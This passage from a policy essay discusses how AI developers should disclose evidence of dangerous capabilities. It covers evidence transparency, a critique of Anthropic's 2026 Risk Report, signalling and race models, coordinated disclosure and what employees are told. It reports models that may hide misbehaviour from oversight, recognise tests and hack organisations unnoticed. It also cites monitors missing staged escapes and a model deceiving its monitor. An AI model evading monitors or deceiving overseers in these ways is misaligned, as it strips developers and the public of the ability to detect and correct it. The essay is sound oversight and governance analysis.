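Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify. By September, many people wanted outside auditors to check the companies' promises and safety arguments. Cotra, who wrote in a personal capacity, thinks such audits are premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the models to pass them. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence first.

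She calls her standard for these investigations *evidence transparency*, which means publishing as much as possible of the empirical evidence behind a conclusion. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators aren't lying, but they could use the evidence to form their own view on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the investigators' judgment.

Cotra claims three benefits. Companies would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies could help set standards, and their incentives are different because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain little from faster progress. People could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

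The second benefit seems the most important for warnings. The first has a drawback because details that help a rival copy a safeguard may appear alongside details that help it build stronger models faster. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's McCandlish gave a similar reason for redacting METR's November study, though he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

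Cotra admits that perfect transparency is impossible, because investigators have limited time and companies will redact their intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on methods but didn't include the prompts or code METR used. Cotra still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of it "is about as good as mine". A good test for any warning is whether a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as the writer can. A developer could apply this test by giving the draft to an outside expert and seeing whether the expert ends up as worried as the developer.

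### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the period up to 15 July, including an unreleased model called Model 2. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, which roughly means a model acting in ways that its developer would reject if fully informed. Mowshowitz goes through this argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

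Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents. It then splits misalignment into forms it already knows about and forms it doesn't. It splits the unknown forms again into *pervasive* misalignment, which shows up across many kinds of input, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. For each form, the risk is a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

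The conclusion rests on eight claims:

| Claim | What Anthropic concludes |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities (can get around oversight without leaving signs of it) | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Severe, pervasive misalignment exists that Anthropic doesn't know about | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment | Low, with less confidence |
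| 5. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. Anthropic's list of eight ways a catastrophe could happen is good enough | Yes |
| 8. Risk that someone engineers misalignment on purpose | Low |

Anthropic concludes from these claims that the risk is arguably very low, but rates it "low" to allow for uncertainty. In February it had said "very low".

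A reader can follow this reasoning but can't recompute the result, because the factors have no numbers. For unknown pervasive misalignment, one reader might interpret "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" to be prevented as 70%, leaving a 30% chance that it isn't. The product, before counting the size of the harm, is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Another reader might use the climate panel's upper limit of 10% for "very unlikely" and a 55% chance of prevention, which gives 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. Both readings are reasonable, but the results differ by a factor of 15.

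The final rating has the same problem. Mowshowitz observes that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", and he would have been inclined to choose "medium" himself. The rating can also stay the same while the risk changes. In its earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison is helpful, but readers can't tell from it whether the risk had risen by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

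Another difficulty is that the claims depend on each other. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the others fail too, since a model that can hide its misbehaviour would make all the reassuring observations worthless. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula shows why this matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if Claim 1 is true and 1 in 50 if it is false, and there is a 5% chance that it is false. Then

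0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011.

With these invented numbers, more than 90% of the risk comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong. Anthropic's confidence in Claim 1 would be the most useful figure it could add under almost any plausible numbers.

The evidence for Claim 1 is mainly that models did badly in tests of hidden reasoning and concealment. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic admits models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic missed its models' hacks of three organisations until it reviewed old test runs. Outsiders can't tell how reassuring that review is. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complains that Anthropic hadn't fully explained which models, dates and types of test those runs covered, or whether it could confirm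 that there were only three incidents.

Some parts of the document are much more precise. To judge whether AI could replace its researchers, Anthropic tested models on problems its staff had already solved and counted how often a model found the underlying cause. Mythos 5 found it 50.3% of the time and Model 2 found it 62.8% of the time. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Outsiders can't rerun the test on Anthropic's internal problems, but they can see the remaining gap and check next time whether it has shrunk.

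Anthropic also described its monitoring in enough detail for readers to criticize it, which a sentence such as "we monitor internal use extensively" would not have allowed. A filter applied before human review cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real ones. Human reviewers then examine around 50 cases a week.

Redactions make the rating harder to check. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, cybersecurity findings helped raise the August rating, but Anthropic withheld some of the details. Anthropic says it redacts text that could increase misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information, but readers cannot tell which reason applies to a given redaction.

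METR has a good remedy for part of this problem, which is to tell readers whether redactions affect its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's November study of Anthropic carried the opposite warning. Readers still can't see what is missing, but they know how much to worry about it.

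According to Mowshowitz, METR's response to the August document questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. METR had reached a similar verdict on the February edition, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low, partly because of a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a set of answers, and that people are bad at this kind of estimate. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and said that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. Much the same concern led Anthropic to declare its threshold met in November.

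METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based only on what Anthropic had presented. A company can therefore reach the right conclusion through a bad argument. The public needs to know when this has happened, because the same argument may lead to the wrong conclusion next year.

Anthropic retrospectively raised its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document for people in security, says the company hadn't noticed this earlier. Anthropic could not have disclosed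 in February what it didn't know, but if it had listed which chats the filters covered and how it had checked, someone might have asked about the contractors.

### Why listeners discount an interested speaker

The companies stand to gain from how people respond to their warnings, and listeners know it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when false statements carry no penalty and nobody can check them, an informed speaker with such an interest can credibly convey some information, but only in rough terms.

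In the simplest version of their model, the danger *m* is a number between 0 and 1. The developer knows it, and the public considers every value equally likely. The public chooses a response *y*, such as how strict to make the rules on AI, and wants *y* to equal *m*. The developer wants *y* to equal *m* + *b*, where *b* is its bias, which the public knows. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between *y* and the value it wants.

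Suppose *b* is 0.1, so the developer always wants a somewhat stronger response than the danger warrants. If the public believed exact numbers, a developer facing a danger of 0.5 would claim 0.6. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would then exaggerate more, and exact numbers would soon give the public no information about the danger.

Two rough messages can remain credible. "Lower" means a danger between 0 and 0.3, and "higher" means one between 0.3 and 1. The public responds with the middle of the stated range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer facing a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, halfway between those two responses, so it has no preference between the messages. Below 0.3 it prefers to say "lower", and above 0.3 it prefers "higher". The developer therefore tells the truth, but the public learns very little.

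With more messages, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, or the developer would be tempted to exaggerate at the boundary. If the narrowest range has width *w*, then *N* ranges have a total width of

*Nw* + 4*b*(0 + 1 + … + (*N* − 1)) = *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*.

This total must equal 1, and *w* must be greater than zero, so 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1. When *b* is 0.1, this expression equals 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so at most two are possible. When *b* is 0.02, it equals 0.8 for five messages and 1.2 for six, so up to five are possible. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the public learns nothing. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture compares this kind of case to an employer asking job applicants how good they are, since they will all say they are good.

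The ranges are also very uneven. With a bias of 0.02, the five messages cover 0 to 0.04, 0.04 to 0.16, 0.16 to 0.36, 0.36 to 0.64, and 0.64 to 1. The most alarming message is the vaguest because the public expects exaggeration there. If the developer wants people to worry less, the order reverses and the most reassuring message covers everything from 0 to 0.36. So people should treat "low" from a company that wants to keep training much as they treat "extremely dangerous" from a company that wants attention. The public often can't tell whether an AI developer wants people to worry more or less, which probably makes it trust both messages less.

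Nobody has measured the bias *b* for any AI company, and unlike the speaker in the model, real companies speak more than once and can lose their reputations. The model is useful mainly because it shows that more emphatic wording won't make a developer's claims more credible. For that, the developer has to reduce its bias, face consequences for lying, or give people something they can check.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older one in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. The older approach fits evidence that others can check. Suppose ten developers can each prove how often their monitors fail. The best one publishes its result, and people assume that the other nine are worse. The best of those nine then has a reason to publish, and so on, until only the worst is silent and people can infer that it is the worst.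 This process breaks down when developers have a good excuse for silence, such as the danger of helping attackers, because a company with poor results can give the same excuse as a company that is being careful. Outside reviewers can help by saying whether the excuse is genuine, even if they can't say what the company withheld.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Experts speaking to the Associated Press in September 2026 accused the companies of using their warnings to write their own safety rules. ABC News, which carried the story, also quoted David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

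Critics had accused OpenAI of something similar in February 2019. The company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose, and withheld the full version over "concerns about malicious applications". It listed possible abuses, such as fake news and spam, but gave no probabilities. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and making the results harder to reproduce. In November OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

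In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz says GPT-2 was harmless but the concern about it was highly reasonable at the time. That seems fair, but the original warning gave people no way to tell a reasonable concern from a publicity stunt. OpenAI did better in November, when it reported that people had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for a smaller version that was already public. These figures showed readers that releasing the full model would make little difference. A developer that withholds a model should say at the start which test it will run and what result would change its mind.

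The companies usually answer the charge by saying that they have made sacrifices for their beliefs. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei's list of sacrifices, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes the delay to Mythos and filters against biological misuse so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser ones.

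These costs are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, since a company interested only in sales would probably have released Mythos sooner. They are much weaker evidence that the leaders are right, because sincere people can badly overestimate a danger, and a costly delay can also bring a company good publicity.

Anthropic's evidence about Mythos itself was a better answer. Anthropic said the model could find serious flaws in nearly all important software, publicly identified many bugs, and gave security companies access so they could fix more. Mowshowitz took the company's word for the rest, reasoning that a false claim would quickly have backfired. Developers would find it much harder to provide similar evidence about loss of control, because there is no list of bugs for others to confirm. Less dramatic evidence, including test logs, failure rates and the spread of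 staff estimates, is therefore more important.

Evidence doesn't settle what the rules should be, so developers should keep their warnings separate from their proposals for regulation. If Larkfield announces that its monitor missed 3 of 50 staged escapes and, in the same document, asks for a licensing law that its smaller rivals can't afford to obey, people will reasonably suspect that it chose the evidence to suit the law. If it publishes the evidence first, in a separate document, people can accept the failure rate even if they oppose the law.

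## Reasons to withhold, and how far they go

Publishing the evidence behind a warning might help attackers, expose the model to theft, spur rivals to go faster, frighten the public or give away trade secrets. Each of these risks can justify leaving out some details or briefly delaying publication, but they rarely justify hiding the danger itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and harms someone or helps someone do harm. Three of his types matter most for AI developers:

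- *Data hazard*: specific data creates the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- *Idea hazard*: a general idea is enough. Someone with the right skills who hears that fission could power a bomb can work out the details, and it helps just to know that a thing is possible.
- *Attention hazard*: the information is already public, but pointing to it makes it more dangerous. An attacker has countless possible weapons to consider, and a debate about defending against one of them tells him where to look.

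Bostrom doesn't estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. He thinks the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard didn't exist. He also warns that an adversary who notices clumsy secrecy may infer that the secret is valuable.

### Details that help attackers

Larkfield's public notice about biological weapons left out the pathogen's name and the prompts, which are data hazards. Announcing the danger at all is harder to defend, because it might give a terrorist group the idea of using AI. But Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of this danger in 2025, so the idea is hardly new, and the group would still need a model that could help it.

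Withholding details works only if the people who need them can get them some other way. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, made forms of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. A US biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods or the mutations. But health agencies wanted to watch for those mutations in wild viruses, and nobody had found a practical way to send the full papers only to them. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and the journals published them that year.

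A developer should therefore withhold whatever would save an attacker substantial work, and arrange in advance how defenders will receive it.

### Security of the model

An announcement can also attract thieves. Someone who steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards and run it anywhere. A description of the company's monitoring could help an intruder, and perhaps a future model, since models learn from public text.

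*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that defenders have time to prepare if attackers either don't know that a capability exists or can't get hold of a model that has it. So a company that has secured its weights can tell people what the model does, and defenders will still have time to prepare. A company with poor security has to rely on secrecy, which is a weak defence when more than two dozen people are willing to talk to Axios.

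A company can delay its announcement while it secures the model's weights, but only briefly. If it still can't announce safely months later, its security is inadequate and it should tell the government immediately. It can withhold details of specific weaknesses until it has fixed them. Larkfield, for example, can publish that its monitor missed 3 of 50 staged escapes without explaining how those three got through.

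### Faster racing by rivals

If Larkfield reveals how far it has got, its rivals may cut corners to catch up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this worry:

1. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
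3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. The teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

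Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, the maximum is 2 and enmity is 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it does best to set its safety level at half that number. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team has to cut its safety level until the other team would gain nothing by undercutting it. That level is the gap between their capabilities divided by the enmity, or 0.1, so the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

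Knowledge can also make the race safer. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4, the gap would be 1.1, and a leader who knew this could take every precaution and still win. To find the overall effect, Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Teams know nobody's capability | Only their own | Everyone's |
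|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1), capability matters a lot (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (*e* = 0.5), capability matters less (*μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both settings, but a company that has just tested its model can't return to it. Its realistic choice is whether to tell rivals, and the safer option depends on the setting.

It also depends on a strong assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption and gave luck a role. In their model of two states, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

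1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 99% of the time if *m* is 50.

This can reverse the result even when enmity is high. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, a state that knows its rival is close still gains too little from cutting safety to justify the risk. Under private knowledge, weak states still take that risk because they think they are probably behind.

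The Cold War provides an example of that gamble. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. On the other hand, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik openly when the two countries were close in the race, and the United States sped up. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

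Being ahead in AI seems to give a company a moderate advantage at present, since the leaders are a few months apart and often overtake each other. That could change if AI starts to do most AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Companies would then have the strongest reason to hide capabilities from rivals at the same time as the public most needs to know about them.

Neither model lets the competitors agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time and can respond to each other. If a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, slowing down together becomes harder, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Hiding capabilities might therefore calm a race between companies that will never cooperate, but it makes cooperation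 harder for companies that are trying to slow down together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

### "It works" and "it is dangerous"

The competitors in all these models already know how dangerous the technology is. In reality, they may learn something new about the danger from a warning. Learning that winning might ruin them can affect rivals quite differently from learning that a method works and success is within reach.

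Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some idea of how dangerous racing must be before firms prefer to slow down. Suppose two equal firms could increase their profits by 6% a year if both raced, and by 3% a year if both went only as fast as safety research allows. Both do better by slowing down once racing carries more than about a 3% annual chance of disaster. A firm that believes the risk is 1% will want to race, but good evidence that it is 5% could persuade the firm to slow down. This holds even though the firms in the model care only about their own lost profits.

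Nuclear fission is a good test of this distinction. In early 1939 physicists had just learned that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released two or more neutrons, these could split further atoms and perhaps power a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists might have to keep such results out of the journals. Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group measured the neutrons and held back their papers. Joliot-Curie's team published in March, and in April it estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. Within days, physicists in Hamburg and Göttingen had written to the German authorities about the possible uses. Szilard and Fermi's group gave up withholding their papers and published too.

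Szilard had more success after the war began. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a discouraging result because his graphite contained impurities. The German project came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence mattered, because at least one German physicist suspected that the graphite was impure. But it is probably the best example of scientists slowing a dangerous rival by withholding a single measurement.

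The American physicists' silence about fission was a clue to their country's bomb project. In early 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a library in Voronezh to look for foreign scientists' responses to his work on fission. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He correctly concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. The letter may not have made much difference, because Stalin's government already had reports from its spies in Britain.

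The neutron results suggested that an atomic bomb might work. Warning governments of the danger would not have deterred them, because they expected the bomb to kill their enemies. Danger discourages a rival only if it threatens the rival too, as losing control of an AI system would. So Larkfield has little reason to hide the failure of its monitoring from competitors, but good reason to hide the training method that lets its model handle long tasks.

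Automated AI research is the hardest case because a company that announces AI has doubled its pace of progress may alarm a rival or make it want to do the same. In 2026, though, the main competitors already believe this is possible and are pursuing it, so they would learn little from the announcement but could benefit a lot from knowing the method.

### Public alarm

Officials often worry that a frank warning will cause panic. Sociologists studying disasters since the 1950s have found that headlong, selfish flight is rare. Enrico Quarantelli concluded in 1954 that people panic mainly when they think their way out is closing. John Drury and his colleagues collected accounts from survivors of the 2005 London Underground bombings and found far more descriptions of people helping each other than of people behaving selfishly. Emergency planners more often find that people ignore a warning or wait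 for someone to confirm it.

These findings come mostly from fires, floods and attacks, where people can do something, such as leave the building. A warning about loss of control gives people no obvious way to protect themselves. In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen reviewed experiments on frightening health messages. They found that messages combining strong fear with an action people felt able to take changed behaviour most, while those that aroused strong fear without such an action produced the most defensive reactions, such as denial. If this carries over to AI, a developer should worry more about people ignoring the warning than about them panicking.

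Hawaii came close to testing this on 13 January 2018, when the state mistakenly sent a phone alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It took 38 minutes to send a correction. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied Twitter posts and found that people expressed fear and tried to verify the alert during those minutes. Afterwards, many complained that they hadn't known what to do and said they no longer trusted the authorities.

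A warning can still cause a damaging rush when people who act first fare better than those who wait. If Larkfield found that its model could empty accounts at a particular bank, customers who heard the bank's name would sensibly withdraw their money, and the bank might fail. Larkfield should let the bank fix the flaw before naming the bank publicly.

Apart from such cases, the risk of alarm is a reason to word a warning carefully and perhaps to spend a day or two preparing officials for questions. To address loss of control, a developer can at least tell people which decision comes next, who will make it and how to object. Keeping the danger secret would only postpone the fear and add distrust when the news came out.

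### Trade secrets

Companies spend a lot on their methods and will invest less if they have to disclose them. This is a stronger reason to withhold a training method, which rivals can copy, than to withhold the fact that a monitor fails 6% of the time, which they can do very little with.

American rules on hazardous chemicals at work make a similar distinction. A manufacturer may withhold an ingredient's identity if it is a genuine trade secret, but it must still describe the chemical's dangers and state that it is withholding the identity. If a doctor treating an emergency needs to know what the chemical is, the manufacturer must tell them immediately.

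Some facts about AI models reveal both their risks and their developer's strategy. For example, disclosing which public model an internal model is related to helps outsiders judge the internal one, but may also alert competitors to a new training run. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first and publishing after a short delay. They also suggest that companies use normalised figures to report how they divide their computing power, so that outsiders can see shifts without learning the raw amounts.

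A company may also claim a trade secret just to avoid embarrassment. Bostrom points out that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that access to secrets was many insiders' main source of power. So someone outside the company has to check such claims.

### Telling defenders first

Software security has a routine for disclosing dangerous information, called *coordinated disclosure*. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publishing it. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. The delay, or embargo, gives the maker time to fix the flaw, and the fixed date discourages stalling.

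Most of the preparation has to happen in the private stage, because details rarely stay secret for long after an announcement. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Software makers prepared fixes in secret and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for about a month, but one of them guessed the flaw within two weeks, and a security company then accidentally published an explanation.

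O'Brien and colleagues adapted this routine to AI after interviewing 66 experts. They give a hypothetical example in which a company discovers, partway through training, that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure:

1. The company is the *finder*. (Outside evaluators, independent researchers or government testers could also play this role.) It reports the capability to a *coordinator*, ideally an office in the US government.
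2. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the right *defender*, in this case the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.
3. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile the company tightens security around the model.
4. Government agencies and the company use the model to find flaws in power grids and other infrastructure, so that their operators can fix them.
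5. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with minimal effect.

The example is plausible, but much of the system it depends on didn't exist when *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* was written. The United States had no central office to receive such reports, and the reporting rule then in place came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies also worried that officials with poor security would leak what they were told. According to the institute's summary, the plan covers only American companies, law and government, so other countries would need to develop their own version.

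The timing is a bigger problem. O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible before the public finds out. In software, whoever finds a flaw sets a deadline for making it public. Without a deadline, a company or government could always say that defenders need longer. The year in the example looks long when the leading companies are only months apart. A fixed delay of 90 days would be a reasonable starting point, with a shorter one if a rival is about to release a similar model.

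The embargo should cover the details without delaying the first public notice. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos when it told the public about the danger without giving attackers a list of unfixed flaws.

Coordinated disclosure helps much less with loss of control. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may then be the most important defender, because it can contain the model or shut it down. Telling defenders first would mostly mean informing people within the company. There may also be no equivalent of a software fix for others to install, so a delay would do little to help them. The developer has hardly any reason to delay telling the public in this case.

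### A test for withholding

A developer that withholds part of the grounds for a warning should state its reason, name an outside reader who sees what it withheld, and set a date when the withholding will end.

A developer's reason for withholding information has to be specific enough to dispute. "This would help someone choose a pathogen" is specific enough, but "security and commercial sensitivity" could cover almost anything, which was the problem with the redactions in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Having to state a reason also discourages withholding for bad reasons, since few companies would want to admit that they withheld something because it might frighten readers.

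The outside reader should be free to say publicly that the company's reason for withholding material is poor, or that the material would change the conclusion. The company shouldn't be able to choose the reader on its own or dismiss one who disagrees.

The end date for withholding information can be a day or an event, such as the release of a fix. Some details, like the recipe for a weapon, may never be safe to publish. The outside reader should review those again on the end date, and the company should have to publish them unless the reader agrees to an extension. End dates matter because information tends to stay secret after the reasons for secrecy are gone, as the calculation about igniting the atmosphere did.

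The wartime physicists sometimes met a standard much like this. In 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper suggesting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that might also undergo fission. Szilard asked him to delay publication for that reason. Turner's fellow physicists had read the paper and agreed with the reason, and the *Physical Review* published it in 1946, after the war.

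Stating that something has been withheld can tip off an attacker, much as the empty journals tipped off Flyorov. That gap was informative because American physicists had been publishing freely and then stopped. If every developer lists withheld items in every regular report, including the dull ones, a new entry reveals much less.

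## What employees should be told and be free to say

An outside reviewer sees the material a company hands over, but employees may know what it left out. A developer has a duty to tell its employees about dangerous capabilities and to let them speak, so that they can supply what is missing.

A company can tell employees about a danger and still keep them from discussing it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the wartime atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left. The authorities asked him not to discuss his reasons, so he told colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He had the information he needed to decide whether to stay, but his colleagues didn't hear his reasons for leaving, which might have changed their own decisions.

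Developers should inform their staff because staff help to create the risk. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield is fixing a model that loses its place in long tasks. She can't sensibly decide whether to do this work unless she knows that the same fix might help the model escape. Unlike the public, she agreed to work there, but her agreement didn't cover dangers that her managers discovered later and kept to themselves.

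The case for letting staff speak depends more on how they can help everyone else. They can read a test log and tell whether the company has summarised it fairly. If a model never leaves the company, they may also be the only people able to object. Such models could soon become common, since Mills reports a debate at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere about whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use.

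### Who knows what inside the company

There is a good security case for *compartmentalization*, which means restricting knowledge to the people who need it for their jobs. If every engineer at Larkfield could copy the model's weights and read the full training recipe, a thief would have to bribe or hack only one of them, rather than the many needed if each knew a small part.

General Leslie Groves restricted what workers on the bomb project were told, and this could have caused a fatal accident at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. Richard Feynman later recalled that army officers there knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons down, so that much less uranium can start a chain reaction in a solution. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw how the plant was handling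 its solutions and warned of the danger. Los Alamos then refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there learned how the material behaved, and the army agreed.

An AI company could make the same mistake. If only Larkfield's executives know that the model can deceive its monitor, the engineers who rely on the monitor won't know to check its work, and nobody can tell the executives if they have misread the evidence. And if the model can break into most companies' networks, a handful of people would hold that power, and no one else could object to how they use it.

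Larkfield can avoid most of this by restricting information about its methods more tightly than information about the model's dangers. Everyone who builds, uses or guards the model should know what it can do and how its safeguards have failed, but very few of them need the training recipe. More people could then leak that the model is dangerous, but the company should be preparing to publish that anyway.

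### Does warning staff mean warning everyone?

On 5 December 1988 an anonymous caller told the American embassy in Helsinki that someone would try to bomb a Pan American flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The US government passed the warning on to other embassies and to airlines. *PanAm 103 and Embassy Moscow* (Smith 2024) describes how senior staff in Moscow considered three options: keep the warning to those who already had it, tell all embassy employees, or tell other Americans in the city too. Smith, who chaired the meeting, would not support telling officials without telling other Americans. The embassy posted the warning in its cafeteria, where journalists, business people and students also ate. *Pan Am 103 and the Birth of No Double Standard* (Gilbert 2023) reproduces the notice, which described the information as unconfirmed and left travel plans to readers'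 discretion.

On 21 December a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103, which had started in Frankfurt, over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The victims' families wanted to know why no other embassy had told the public. The Los Angeles Times (1988) said a dozen employees in Moscow had reportedly changed their travel plans. But according to The Herald's *Officials did not cancel trips on Lockerbie flight*, a State Department official later testified that the airline's records showed no government staff had cancelled seats on that plane because of the warning. Both accounts could be true if the Moscow employees had booked other flights. A second Los Angeles Times (1988) report said that few State Department officials abroad had known of the threat and that at least three department officials were on board.

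In 1990 Congress banned officials from telling only selected travellers about a threat to civil aviation, unless only those travellers were threatened. The U.S. State Department then adopted a similar rule, its *no double standard* policy, for other dangers. The department's manual chapter *Consular Information Program, Messages for U.S. Citizens, and the No Double Standard* (2012) generally requires that threat information shared with officials also reach private citizens who face the same threat. An embassy can still privately warn a company if attackers are targeting only that company.

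By this standard, a developer that warns its staff about an epidemic or loss of control should warn everyone, because other people would face the same dangers. But if a model had been tricking Larkfield's employees into revealing their passwords, the company could reasonably warn only them.

The policy allows an embassy to inform people who can investigate a threat, counter it or help decide whom else to tell. Larkfield could likewise give its security team the details of a monitoring failure without publishing them immediately. But if it tells all its employees in a memo that the next model may escape, it should give the public the same warning within a day or so, without the technical details.

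If the rule requires an organisation to share with the public every warning it gives its staff, the organisation can avoid warning the public by not warning its staff. The State Department's manual tells embassies to share news of a new threat only with people who have a "need to know", so that the embassies don't break the policy. Smith believes that after Lockerbie the government never again sent embassies an unclassified message of this kind. For AI companies, the rule would therefore work only if they also had a separate duty to inform staff.

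### The right to warn

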